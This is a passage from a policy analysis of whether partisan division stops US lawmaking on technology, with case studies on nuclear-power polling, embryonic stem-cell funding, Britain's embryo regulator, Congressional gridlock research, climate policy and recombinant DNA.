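Republican and Democratic voters have converged less than their leaders have. The table uses party figures from Riffkin's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* (2016), Gallup (2015, 2026), Gallup's 2025 poll, Pew's 2025 survey and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). Each pair lists Republican support first.

| Question | Earlier poll | Gap | Latest poll | Gap |
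|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: favour using nuclear energy | 76% v 54% (2009) | 22 | 74% v 46% (2025) | 28 |
| Gallup: put more emphasis on it | 47% v 24% (2015) | 23 | 50% v 41% (2026) | 9 |
| Pew: favour more nuclear plants | 53% v 37% (2020) | 16 | 69% v 52% (2025) | 17 |
| Pew: government should encourage it | 42% v 32% (2022) | 10 | 54% v 38% (2026) | 16 |

Only one of the four gaps narrowed. That comparison probably rests on about 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats in each poll, so the gap in either poll could be off by about ten points. In 2026, Gallup found the parties closer on nuclear power than on any other energy source, but this is partly because they are so far apart on the others, with gaps of 59 points on wind and 49 on solar. Such a divide can grow quickly. In Pew's polls, the share of Republicans who wanted the country to give renewable energy priority over fossil fuels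 fell from 65% in 2020 to 28% in 2026.

The polls don't show when the parties began to divide over nuclear power. Gallup first asked its question about using nuclear energy in 1994, two decades after reactor orders began to collapse, and its results by party, which start in 2001, show Republicans more favourable from the beginning. *Nuclear reactions* (1985) found that, apart from gender, most demographic factors had only a modest influence on people's views. The gender gap is still larger than the party gap. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more plants, a difference of 30 points, compared with 17 points between the parties.

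Presidents have had little success changing Democrats' minds about nuclear power. Obama announced loan guarantees for new reactors in early 2010, but Gallup's *U.S. Support for Nuclear Power Climbs to New High of 62%* (2010) found 51% of Democrats in favour of nuclear power soon afterwards, almost the same as a year earlier. The students in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment followed their party much more readily, perhaps because the plan they were judging was unfamiliar, whereas many voters had held opinions about reactors for years. Energy prices may matter more than presidents. Between 2015 and 2016, support fell from 68% to 53% among Republicans and from 42% to 34% among Democrats, which Riffkin attributes to cheap petrol.

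Question wording also makes a large difference. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) found that 77% of both Republicans and Democrats would support converting retired coal plants to nuclear power. But the group campaigns on climate change, and its question asked people to suppose that the new plants would be cleaner and more reliable.

The ADVANCE Act got 88 votes in the Senate despite a party gap of about 20 points among voters. Few people are likely to choose a senator based on reactor licensing, so Democrats could vote for the bill at little risk. Polls that show a party gap are therefore no better at predicting what Congress will do than polls that show agreement.

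### Trump and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, reconsider its assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation, and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, before the end of his term. Senate Democrats objected that the president was undermining an independent safety regulator. In July the Senate confirmed the Republican commissioner David Wright to a new term by 50 votes to 39. In January 2026 Trump made another of his appointees, Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman.

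These actions have divided the parties over who should control the regulator, but so far they have not turned Democrats against reactors. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, backed new plants in her state in 2025. The two 2026 polls, both taken after the orders, show no Democratic backlash. Gallup found that 42% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, up ten points since 2021. Pew Research Center found that 38% wanted the government to encourage it, up from 32% in 2022, although that increase had already happened by 2023. An accident at a plant licensed under the new rules would test Democratic support much more severely, because Democrats could blame it on Trump's changes.

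The partisan divide over nuclear power has faded among politicians, but much less among voters. The Democrats took 40 years to change their position, from their 1980 platform to their 2020 one, and they needed a new reason, climate change, to reconsider. Supporters of regulating another technology could wait a long time for a similar change. They might also dislike the result, since the parties eventually agreed to make reactors easier to license.

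## What did abortion politics do to the rules for stem-cell research?

The political dispute behind human embryonic stem-cell research is older than the technology, whereas American politicians took sides on nuclear power after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Scientists first isolated the cells in 1998, but various policies had kept federal money out of research on human embryos since the late 1970s.

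Most cells in the body do a single job, but embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell. Scientists hoped to use them to replace cells lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, researchers usually obtain them from an embryo about five days old that a clinic created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for patients who no longer need it. Removing the cells destroys the embryo. The cells can then keep dividing in the laboratory for months or years, providing a supply called a *stem-cell line* that other laboratories can use without destroying another embryo.

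Many opponents of abortion object to taking stem cells from embryos. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic groups hold that every person's dignity begins at conception, so no medical benefit could justify it. Supporters of the research reply that clinics would discard the spare embryos anyway. In 2004 more than 200 members of the House wrote that an estimated 400,000 frozen embryos would probably be destroyed unless patients donated them to research. That overstated the supply, because patients were keeping the vast majority of these embryos to have children later and had set aside only about 11,000 for research, according to a survey described in the 2009 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*.

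### A dispute older than the cells

In the 1970s, federal rules prohibited government support for IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had given its advice. The board started work in 1978, the year of the first IVF birth. In May 1979 it concluded that the research was ethically acceptable and that the government could fund it. The health department never acted on the report, and it dissolved the board in 1980. But the rule requiring the board's review stayed in force, so no application could go forward. The Guttmacher Institute calls this a de facto moratorium on federal funding and notes that IVF research continued despite it.

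Party conflict didn't start the moratorium, but it probably prolonged it. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, was president when the board lapsed, and the department seems to have let it lapse for reasons unconnected with the report. Hoke's *New Funds Possible for Embryo Research* notes that the administrations of the next two presidents, the Republicans Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, opposed abortion. Neither administration appointed a new board. Congress set up its own bioethics board in the 1980s, but its twelve members, all legislators, disagreed so much about abortion that they delayed the start of a report on fetal research, according to Hostetler's *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*.

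In 1993, when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, Congress abolished the requirement for the board's review. A panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, then recommended paying for some embryo research, including, in limited circumstances, the creation of embryos for research. On 2 December 1994, a few weeks after Republicans had won both chambers of Congress, President Clinton ruled out paying for the creation of embryos but left open funding for research on spare IVF embryos.

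NIH was still preparing rules for that research when the new Congress stopped it. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, by the Republican representative Jay Dickey, became law on 26 January 1996 as part of a spending bill. It bars the health department from paying to create embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. Congress has to renew the ban every year, and The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* notes that it has done so under presidents and majorities of both parties. Democrats who wanted to drop the ban would have had to risk a fight over the whole health budget, which may be why they never did.

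### Paying to use the cells but not to obtain them

Two American teams announced in November 1998 that they had isolated the cells, using private money from the company Geron. In January 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that Dickey-Wicker did not cover research on the cells themselves, because a stem cell is not an embryo and cannot become one. Under her reading, the government could pay scientists to study a stem-cell line but not to obtain one from an embryo. Since then, the federal dispute has mostly been about whether the government should fund research on these cells.

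Clinton's officials published funding guidelines in August 2000, but George W. Bush took office before NIH had approved any grants under them. On 9 August 2001 Bush allowed federal funding of research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, though only for lines that already existed, where "the life and death decision has already been made". He did not want taxpayers' money to encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. NIH listed 78 eligible lines, but only 21 turned out to be available. These were harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer lines. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, told a Senate hearing in March 2007 that he could not see how research could keep up its momentum with them.

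The Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act would have removed Bush's cut-off date. NIH could have funded work on any stem-cell line from spare IVF embryos, if the patients consented and received no payment. Both chambers passed it twice. The party figures in the table come from Baptist News Global for the 2005 and final votes, and from The Washington Times (2006) and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 127* for the others.

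| Vote | For | Against | Republicans for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 24 May 2005 | 238 | 194 | 50 | 14 |
| Senate, 18 July 2006 | 63 | 37 | 19 | 1 |
| Senate, 11 April 2007 | 63 | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| House, 7 June 2007 | 247 | 176 | 37 | 16 |

Bush vetoed the first bill on 19 July 2006, the first veto of his presidency. The House tried to override the veto the same day, but the vote of 235 to 193 was 51 short of two-thirds (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Acts Which Failed to Become Laws*, 2007). Democrats won both chambers that November but still lacked the votes to override a veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Stem cell bill passes House, but faces certain veto* put the House 35 votes short in 2007. The Senate would have been one vote short even if three absent Democrats had voted. Bush vetoed the second bill on 20 June 2007, arguing in his *Message to the Senate* (2007)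 that it would compel taxpayers to support the deliberate destruction of embryos.

The two vetoes produced gridlock in Krehbiel's sense. Both times, the bill had the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster but not the 67 needed to override a veto.

The parties were also only partly divided over the bill. About a third of Republican senators voted for it in each year. Many of the 50 Republicans who supported it in the House in 2005 had strong anti-abortion records, Baptist News Global reported. The anti-abortion movement had more influence through the president. Social conservatives were a core part of his party's base, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Defies the President on Stem Cells* pointed out, and he would have lost their support if he had compromised. He may also have believed what he said about embryos.

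Congress agreed on measures that did not involve destroying spare embryos. The House voted 431 to 1 for a bill on collecting stem cells from umbilical-cord blood (ProPublica's *House Vote 205*), and a version became law in December 2005. In July 2006 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to ban the use of tissue from pregnancies begun to supply it (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 204*).

Even a bill to promote ways of obtaining similar stem cells without destroying embryos failed in the House, also in July 2006. Vote Smart lists the vote as 273 to 154, which fell short of the two-thirds needed under the fast procedure House leaders had used. Some members probably saw the bill as political cover for opposing the main stem-cell bill. Bush ordered much the same policy in June 2007, on the day of his second veto.

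### Obama's order and the pause of 2026

President Obama revoked Bush's limits by executive order on 9 March 2009. NIH guidelines issued that July allowed scientists to use federal money to study lines from spare IVF embryos, regardless of when the lines were created, if the donors had consented in writing and had not been paid. By January 2013 NIH had approved 200 lines. Obama's order could not override the Dickey-Wicker amendment, so federal money still could not pay for creating new lines.

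Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, challenged the policy in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. They argued that studying a line is part of "research in which" someone destroys an embryo, even if the destruction happened years earlier in another laboratory. A federal judge found their argument strong enough to halt the funding on 23 August 2010, but an appeals court let it resume on 9 September. In 2012 the appeals court accepted the health department's narrower reading of "research", under which it begins only once the cells exist. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 7 January 2013, leaving Rabb's 1999 distinction in place.

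A statute would have been more secure than an executive order. The Congressional Research Service records that bills to write Obama's policy into law failed to pass in the next two Congresses. Democrats had large majorities and a sympathetic president in 2009 and 2010, so a veto cannot explain the bills' failure in those years. Perhaps the order made legislation less urgent, because scientists already had the money.

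The policy therefore remained easy for a later administration to change. On 23 January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem-cell lines while it asked the public whether other methods could replace them. Scientists can still use the 503 lines it had already approved. NIH (2026) bases the decision on a decline in applications, with no new approvals since December 2023, and the growing use of *induced pluripotent stem cells*. These are ordinary adult cells, such as skin cells, that researchers reprogram to behave like embryonic ones without using an embryo. Two teams first did this with human cells in November 2007.

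Scientific societies objected to the registry pause. The Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research warned it could jeopardise treatments. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) reports that a federation of American biology societies also asked NIH to lift the pause. The comment period closed on 24 April, and NIH has posted a notice of the pause on its stem-cell website.

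NIH's technical reasons have some merit, because the alternatives have improved. But a shortage of applications hardly requires an agency to stop accepting them. The day before, NIH had ended its support for research using fetal tissue from elective abortions, partly to reduce "ethical concerns". Scientific American recounts that the first Trump administration restricted that research and the Biden administration lifted the restrictions in 2021. Abortion politics seems likely to have influenced the decision on stem cells too, although its practical effect is much smaller than that of Bush's limits.

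### What the funding fight left unregulated

Congress was deadlocked mainly over who should pay for the research, but it also failed to agree on limits for private scientists. In 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 for a bill that would have made it a crime for anyone, with or without federal money, to create a cloned human embryo. It passed a similar bill in 2003, but both stalled in the Senate. In most states a company could still create embryos, take their cells and sell the results. In January 2009 Geron, which had paid for the discoveries of 1998, got permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an embryonic stem-cell treatment on patients with spinal injuries. The FDA examines whether such a treatment is safe and works, but does not decide which embryos a scientist may use.

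Fertility clinics also had few federal rules. A 1992 law requires them to report their success rates, and the FDA requires egg and sperm donors to be tested for infectious disease. No federal agency licenses the clinics or limits how many embryos they create.

Withholding federal money weakened oversight, because NIH regulates mainly through the conditions on its grants. Its 2009 guidelines, for example, bar researchers from influencing a patient's decision to create embryos, but scientists who take no federal money can ignore them. In 1993 a House committee complained of the same problem with IVF, saying that the moratorium left the field to the private sector "without regulation or clear ethical or medical guidelines". In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote voluntary guidelines for stem-cell research to make up for the lack of federal rules.

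The outcome suited neither side very well. Opponents of the research kept taxpayers from funding it but did not stop private laboratories from destroying embryos, and supporters lost years of federal funding. Hayes (2006), in *Does the Senate vote on stem-cell research matter?*, hoped that the cross-party votes of July 2006 were a step towards proper oversight, but Congress never created a regulator. Abortion politics probably made it harder to create one. A legislator who thinks an embryo is a person can hardly vote for an agency that licenses the destruction of embryos, and scientists had reason to fear what a president opposed to their work might do with such an agency.

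The American case is therefore mostly indirect evidence on whether party division stops regulation. Apart from the proposed bans on cloning, the main bills that failed would have expanded research, and the unregulated companies did not need those bills.

### California, Missouri and the ballot

Supporters of embryonic stem-cell research who could not change federal policy turned to the states. In November 2004, with the support of Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71. It made stem-cell research a right under the state constitution and let the state borrow $3 billion to fund it over ten years. This averaged $300 million a year for all kinds of stem-cell research, with priority for embryonic research. NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008.

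Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York also funded stem-cell research, partly to keep scientists from leaving. Missouri voted for Bush in 2004, but in 2006 51.2% of its voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting any stem-cell research that federal law allows. In 2020 California's voters approved another $5.5 billion for their state's programme through Proposition 14, though with only 51% in favour. By then federal money was available again, so the original argument for a state programme was much weaker.

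State funding replaced some of the missing federal money but was wasteful. Under Bush's policy, laboratories that used newer stem-cell lines had to keep them separate from anything the federal government had paid for, and some built second laboratories to do so. Some states funded the work, but Louisiana prohibited research on IVF embryos and Arizona prohibited the use of public money for cloning embryos.

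### Did voters or politicians divide first?

Most Americans supported the research while Bush was blocking the bill. The share who told Gallup that using stem cells from human embryos was morally acceptable rose from 52% in 2002 to 64% in 2007. The Genetics and Public Policy Center found 67% approval, according to beSpacific's *House Fails to Override Presidential Veto of Stem Cell Research Bill*. *President Bush, Sign the Stem Cell Research Bill into Law!* (2007), from the office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who was campaigning for the bill, cites a poll showing 72%. Questions that mention cures tend to get more favourable answers than questions that mention embryos, but all of these polls found majority support.

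These totals cannot show when Republican and Democratic voters began to disagree, and the main series of polls started too late to show it either. Gallup first asked its question in 2002, and the review of stem-cell polls by Matthew Nisbet and Amy Becker covers 2002 to 2010. By then, politicians had been fighting over embryo research for years. Dickey-Wicker became law before human embryonic stem cells had been isolated, so few voters can have had an opinion about them at the time.

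So politicians probably divided first, as they did over race in Carmines and Stimson's study. The political scientist Greg Adams found that members of Congress also divided by party over abortion before voters did. But religious voters did not necessarily need a party leader to tell them what to think about stem cells. Someone who already believed that life begins at conception could form a position after hearing how scientists obtain the cells. Most new technologies are less closely connected to a moral question that people have already answered.

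### Britain's licensing authority

Britain faced the same moral question and created a regulator. In 1982 the government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider IVF and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, but only under licence from a new public authority. Three members opposed any embryo research.

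Parliament nearly banned the research in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister. The bill failed because its opponents used up the time available for it. Scientists, doctors and patients' groups then campaigned for five years, while medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme.

When the government introduced its own bill, it let members choose between a ban and licensed research in a *free vote*, without instructions from party leaders. They chose licensed research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up an authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, whether publicly or privately funded, and made unlicensed embryo research a crime.

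The 1990 Act allowed research for only a few purposes, mainly to do with fertility and inherited disease. In December 2000 the Commons voted 366 to 174 to add research into serious diseases, and the House of Lords agreed a month later. The change opened the way for work on stem cells. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, moved his laboratory to Britain in 2001 to get public support. In another free vote in 2008, members of Parliament decided by 336 to 176 not to ban embryos that combine human and animal material.

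Early legislation explains part of the difference. Britain's regulator began licensing in August 1991, about seven years before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells, so Parliament only had to extend the regulator's powers. But Congress also acted early, with the Dickey-Wicker amendment, and Germany made destructive embryo research a crime in 1990. Early laws last whether they permit the research or forbid it. British supporters of embryo research benefited from not having a law sooner, because the Commons would have banned the research in 1985.

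The link between party and views on abortion probably matters more. British parties have long treated abortion as a matter of conscience, and Parliament changed the time limit for abortions in the same 1990 Act. Although 193 members voted against embryo research, they came from different parties, so neither party had a reason to make repeal part of its programme after the next election. In the United States, opponents of abortion had become a large part of the Republican Party's support, so a Republican president had to consider them even when most voters disagreed with them.

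Parliamentary government also helped. Ministers provided a properly drafted bill and enough time to debate it, which Powell had lacked, though they did not order their members to support the research, as governments usually do with their bills. Britain also had no president who could veto the result. The American majorities of 2006 and 2007 would have been large enough to change the law in Britain, so the veto is enough to explain why those two bills failed. It does not explain why Congress never voted on a licensing authority like Britain's, which is more likely due to the connection between abortion and party.

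## Does a party divide by itself stop laws from passing?

Measuring how often party division stops laws from passing requires a count of many issues, including those Congress settled with little conflict. A few famous disputes, such as those over social media, nuclear power and stem-cell research, are not enough. Political scientists have made two such counts, and their results seem at first to conflict. Sarah Binder finds that Congress leaves a growing share of important issues unresolved, while James Curry and Frances Lee find that the laws Congress does pass are nearly as bipartisan as they were in the 1970s.

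### Counting the failures

Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, listed every legislative issue discussed in the unsigned editorials of the New York Times from 1947 to 2012. An issue counted as salient if the paper ran at least four editorials on it within one two-year Congress. Binder then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on it before that Congress ended. The gridlock score is the number of salient issues left unresolved, divided by the number on the list.

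The share of salient issues that Congress leaves unresolved has risen over the decades. In 2011–12, with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, it reached 71%, tying 1999–2000 for the worst record since the Second World War. It was nearly thirty percentage points lower in the previous Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Even 71% is probably too low, because Binder counted partial measures as successes, including a 2012 highway law that lasted two years instead of the traditional six.

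To see whether polarisation explained the rise, Binder measured the size of the political centre, defining moderates as legislators whose voting records lie closer to the midpoint between the parties than to the middle of their own party. Gridlock increased as moderates became scarcer and the parties moved apart. It also increased when the House and Senate disagreed with each other, whichever party controlled them. Divided government seemed to increase gridlock too, but the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The main reason was 2003–04, when Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency but 60% of the agenda still failed, compared with an average of 40% under one-party control. Senators filibustered six salient measures on the floor in that Congress, and three of the measures failed. *The Bicameral Roots of Congressional Deadlock* (2020) concludes, more narrowly,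 that polarisation reduces lawmaking only under a particular pattern of divided government.

Binder's results are also some evidence against the "Secret Congress" argument that attention hurts a bill. Congress failed to act on about 54% of the issues that the Times mentioned only once in a Congress, but on about 43% of those it mentioned five or more times. However, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and an issue with a single editorial may have had no sponsor who cared much about it. The averages also cover 65 years, so they could hide a change in the more polarised recent decades.

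A crisis can interrupt this pattern for the issues it directly affects. In 2001–02, only 34% of 35 salient issues went unresolved. Eight of the 35 arose from the attacks of 11 September, and Congress acted on all eight. About 12 of the other 27, or 44%, went unresolved, so the unity after the attacks did not extend far beyond the issues they raised. *Legislating in polarized times* (Binder, 2018) suggests that agreement is still possible when both parties think refusing would hurt them too much.

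### Counting the successes

Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, update the evidence from their book *The Limits of Party* (2020). They listed 312 priorities of majority parties in Congress from 1985 to 2024, using leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers leaders reserve for such priorities. Of the 312, 152 led to a law.

In 54% of its successes, the majority party began with a partisan proposal and dropped the contentious parts to win votes from the other side. In 33% it sought broad support from the start, and in 8% it traded some of its own priorities for some of the minority's. It passed a law over the minority's opposition, without significant concessions, in only 14% of successes, or about 21 laws. Those laws made up roughly 7% of the priorities that majority parties announced. A few laws fit more than one description. The pattern was much the same in the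 2010s as in the 1980s.

Laws in general have broad support too. Over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law received 77 votes in the Senate and 78% of the vote in the House. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that majorities of both parties supported more than 80% of the laws enacted since 2012.

Some of these laws dealt with very partisan subjects. After Donald Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, Congress rewrote the 1887 law on counting electoral votes. A group of 16 senators from both parties limited their bill to fixing that law and refused to add provisions on voting rights or campaign finance. House Democrats wrote a broader version, which Republicans overwhelmingly rejected. The senators' version, with some changes, passed in December 2022 as part of a spending package. Congress can sometimes pass a law about an event that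 divides the parties, if the sponsors can find a part of the problem on which neither party needs to win.

### Why the two counts are compatible

Binder counts how many issues led to action. Curry and Lee's figures on bipartisanship cover only who voted for the laws that passed, so they leave out every bill that died. Suppose Congress faces 100 important issues. In a mild period it resolves 60, 54 of them with support from both parties. In a polarised period it resolves only 30, 26 of them with support from both parties. Gridlock rises from 40% to 70%, but the share of laws with bipartisan support falls only from 90% to 87%.

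This fits Krehbiel's model, in which the bills that pass usually have votes from both parties. A high bipartisan share among laws is therefore weak evidence that party division does little harm. Curry and Lee made much the same point to the Niskanen Center in 2020, writing that legislation generally passes by large bipartisan majorities "or not at all". On their own list, 160 of the 312 priorities, or 51%, never led to a law.

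Researchers still disagree about the trend. Curry and Lee point out that Congress now passes fewer but longer laws, and that the total number of pages has not fallen, with records set in 2019–20 and 2021–22. But page counts are a poor measure of whether Congress dealt with a particular problem, because a spending package can run to thousands of pages without addressing it. Binder's list can err in the other direction, because it reflects what the editors of one liberal newspaper thought Congress should take up, including things that party leaders had no intention of trying.

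For a technology bill, the causes of failure matter more than the trend. According to a discussion for the Niskanen Center, *The Limits of Party* estimates that divisions inside the majority party account for about half of its failures, a share that has not changed significantly since the 1980s. Every party that controlled both chambers and the presidency failed on at least one of its top priorities because its own members disagreed.

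The House had an extreme case of this in 2023, when a split among Republicans produced both gridlock and bipartisan laws. Good Authority's *Why Congress's 2023 was so dismal* (2023), also by Binder, counts only 30 new laws by 26 December, the fewest in a year since at least the start of the Nixon administration. Hardline Republicans had joined Democrats four times to vote down the terms of debate their own leaders had set. To keep the government open, the leaders used a fast procedure that needs two-thirds of the House, and passed bills largely with Democratic votes.

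### How climate policy became partisan

Climate policy is a closer test of what happens when a particular issue becomes partisan than evidence on how far apart the parties are in general, because the parties largely agreed on climate before they divided. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, with President Reagan's support. In 1992 it approved the United Nations climate convention so easily that nobody asked for a recorded vote. In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment.

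In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a series drawn from a report for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger blames the change on particular people's choices. Climate scientists and environmental groups allied themselves with Democrats, above all Al Gore, who had led hearings on climate research in the House. They did not look for a Republican of similar standing, although many Republicans were still receptive. When Gore became Bill Clinton's running mate in 1992, environmental organisations that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed the ticket.

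Two failed policies followed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. It exempted one industry after another, which weakened the tax and encouraged more industries to ask for exemptions. It eventually replaced the proposal with a small petrol tax. Some of the representatives who had voted for the energy tax were hurt by that vote in the 1994 elections. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The administration then signed the Kyoto Protocol, which had those terms, but never submitted it to the Senate for ratification.

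The industry was also gaining allies. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and political contributions. Conservative think tanks published work that cast doubt on climate science, though little of it appeared before 1996. Oil companies had not previously favored Republicans strongly.

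Public attention to climate change rose sharply around the Kyoto negotiations, when the administration campaigned for a treaty. Surveys found the same overall level of support for action before and after the campaign, but the publicity had moved strong Democrats towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

To explain the Republican half of that shift, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republican voters became sceptical mainly in reaction to Democratic politicians, rather than by following Republican ones. They compared scepticism in nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with the messages in news coverage. According to Big Think, Democratic statements in favour of climate science increased first and Republican scepticism rose afterwards, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the statements. An experiment with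 nearly 3,000 adults also supported their explanation. The order of events makes it unlikely that politicians were just responding to voters, though a third factor could still have influenced both.

Some divisions over science do not come from party cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news had no effect on their views of evolution. Evolution, like the status of an embryo, involves beliefs people already hold.

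### Did the divide cost the environmental movement its laws?

AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* argues that a party divide did, by itself, stop environmental laws from passing. Heninger counted the major environmental statutes from each presidential term, using those named in two government guides and the major amendments and precursors that Wikipedia lists for each. The counts were high from the 1960s to the 1980s and much lower once the issue became partisan in the 1990s. Treaties followed a similar pattern. The Senate unanimously ratified four in the 1970s and 1980s and also ratified the 1992 convention, but it did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

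Presidents could still act without Congress, but their successors could undo what they did. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which Bill Clinton had signed. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. Air pollution rules also changed with the president.

The chronology is sound, but the causal argument is much weaker. Heninger rejects several broad explanations and concludes that the environmental movement's alliances must have been responsible. This argument by elimination omits a plausible alternative. By the 1990s, climate policy had begun to threaten the profits of a very powerful industry, which would have sought political protection whatever environmentalists did. Heninger also offers little evidence about what the movement, as opposed to Clinton and Gore, chose to do in those years,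 and does not say which Republican could have played Gore's part. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* relies on a comparison with less partisan countries, which supports the argument only if those countries otherwise resemble the United States.

Without the alliance with Democrats, both parties might have supported climate action, but it is also possible that neither would have done much. Gore came very close to winning the presidency in 2000, and if he had won, the climate movement might have considered having a president on its side worth losing Republican support.

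The count of laws has problems too. Congress needs to create a framework for clean air or clean water only once, so the number of founding statutes would eventually have fallen even if the parties had kept cooperating. Including amendments reduces this problem but does not remove it. By Binder's measure, gridlock rose on salient issues generally, so some of the decline was not specific to the environment. Comparing environmental bills with bills on subjects that stayed bipartisan over the same years would be more convincing.

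Some environmental measures also passed after the parties divided over the environment. In 2016 the House voted 403 to 12 to overhaul the regulation of toxic chemicals. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to ratify an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons. Chemical manufacturers supported both. The divide evidently does not stop every environmental bill, and the affected industry's position can matter more.

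### What one party can do alone

The main climate bills are better evidence of how party division affects lawmaking. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to limit greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it. It never came to a vote in the Senate, although Democrats held 60 seats there for part of that Congress. Because almost no Republican senators would vote for it, its supporters needed nearly every Democrat, including those from states that depended on coal and heavy industry, and they could not get enough of them.

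So the failure had two causes that are hard to separate. Democrats disagreed among themselves, as majority parties usually do, and because of the party divide they could not get the dozen Republican votes that would have made up for the Democrats who objected. This complicates the estimate that half of majority-party failures come from internal divisions, since some of those divisions would not have mattered if the other party had supplied votes.

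Thirteen years later Democrats passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes. The Senate was evenly split, and the vice-president broke the tie. Democrats used *budget reconciliation*, a procedure that is exempt from the filibuster but open only to measures on taxes, spending and debt. The law could therefore pay companies and households to use cleaner energy, but it could not contain a general limit on emissions like the one in the 2009 bill.

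In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and another tie-breaking vote, to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended or phased out many of the law's clean-energy tax credits. Businesses had already invested billions of dollars in the expectation of receiving them. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, complained of the "inconsistency and unpredictability", and objections like his led to a slower phase-out for some credits.

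Curry and Lee count seven cases since 2009 in which a party won a clear victory on a party-line vote. Each time, that party held both chambers and the presidency, and in all but one case it used a procedure that avoids the filibuster. Curry and Lee argue that laws passed this way are unusually likely to be reversed. That is plausible, but the Affordable Care Act, one of the seven, has survived repeated attempts at repeal. A one-party law may last if enough people come to depend on it before the other party takes power.

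Reconciliation is of limited use for regulating a technology. A majority could use it to fund research or tax a product, but a licensing system or a safety standard would usually fall outside it because the effect on the budget would be incidental, so a party would still need 60 votes to pass one.

### Bills that failed or stalled without a party fight

If party division were the main obstacle, bills on technologies without it should pass fairly easily. Three cases suggest otherwise.

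**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes. NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976, but these applied only to the laboratories it funded. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone, including private companies. The Carter administration wanted a law, and Democrats held 61 seats in the Senate and more than two-thirds of the House.

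No bill passed either chamber. Sponsors disagreed about whether to create a new regulatory commission, as Senator Edward Kennedy proposed, and whether cities and states could set stricter rules than the federal government. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already written its own. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills and presented new evidence that the risks were smaller than they had feared. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September 1977, and interest had largely faded by the end of 1978. NIH kept its guidelines and gradually relaxed them, and companies mostly complied voluntarily. This may not count as gridlock, because many legislators stopped believing a law was needed.

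In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill by 53 to 2. Both opponents were Democrats from California, whose strong privacy law the bill would have displaced. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, shared their concern and did not schedule a vote. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

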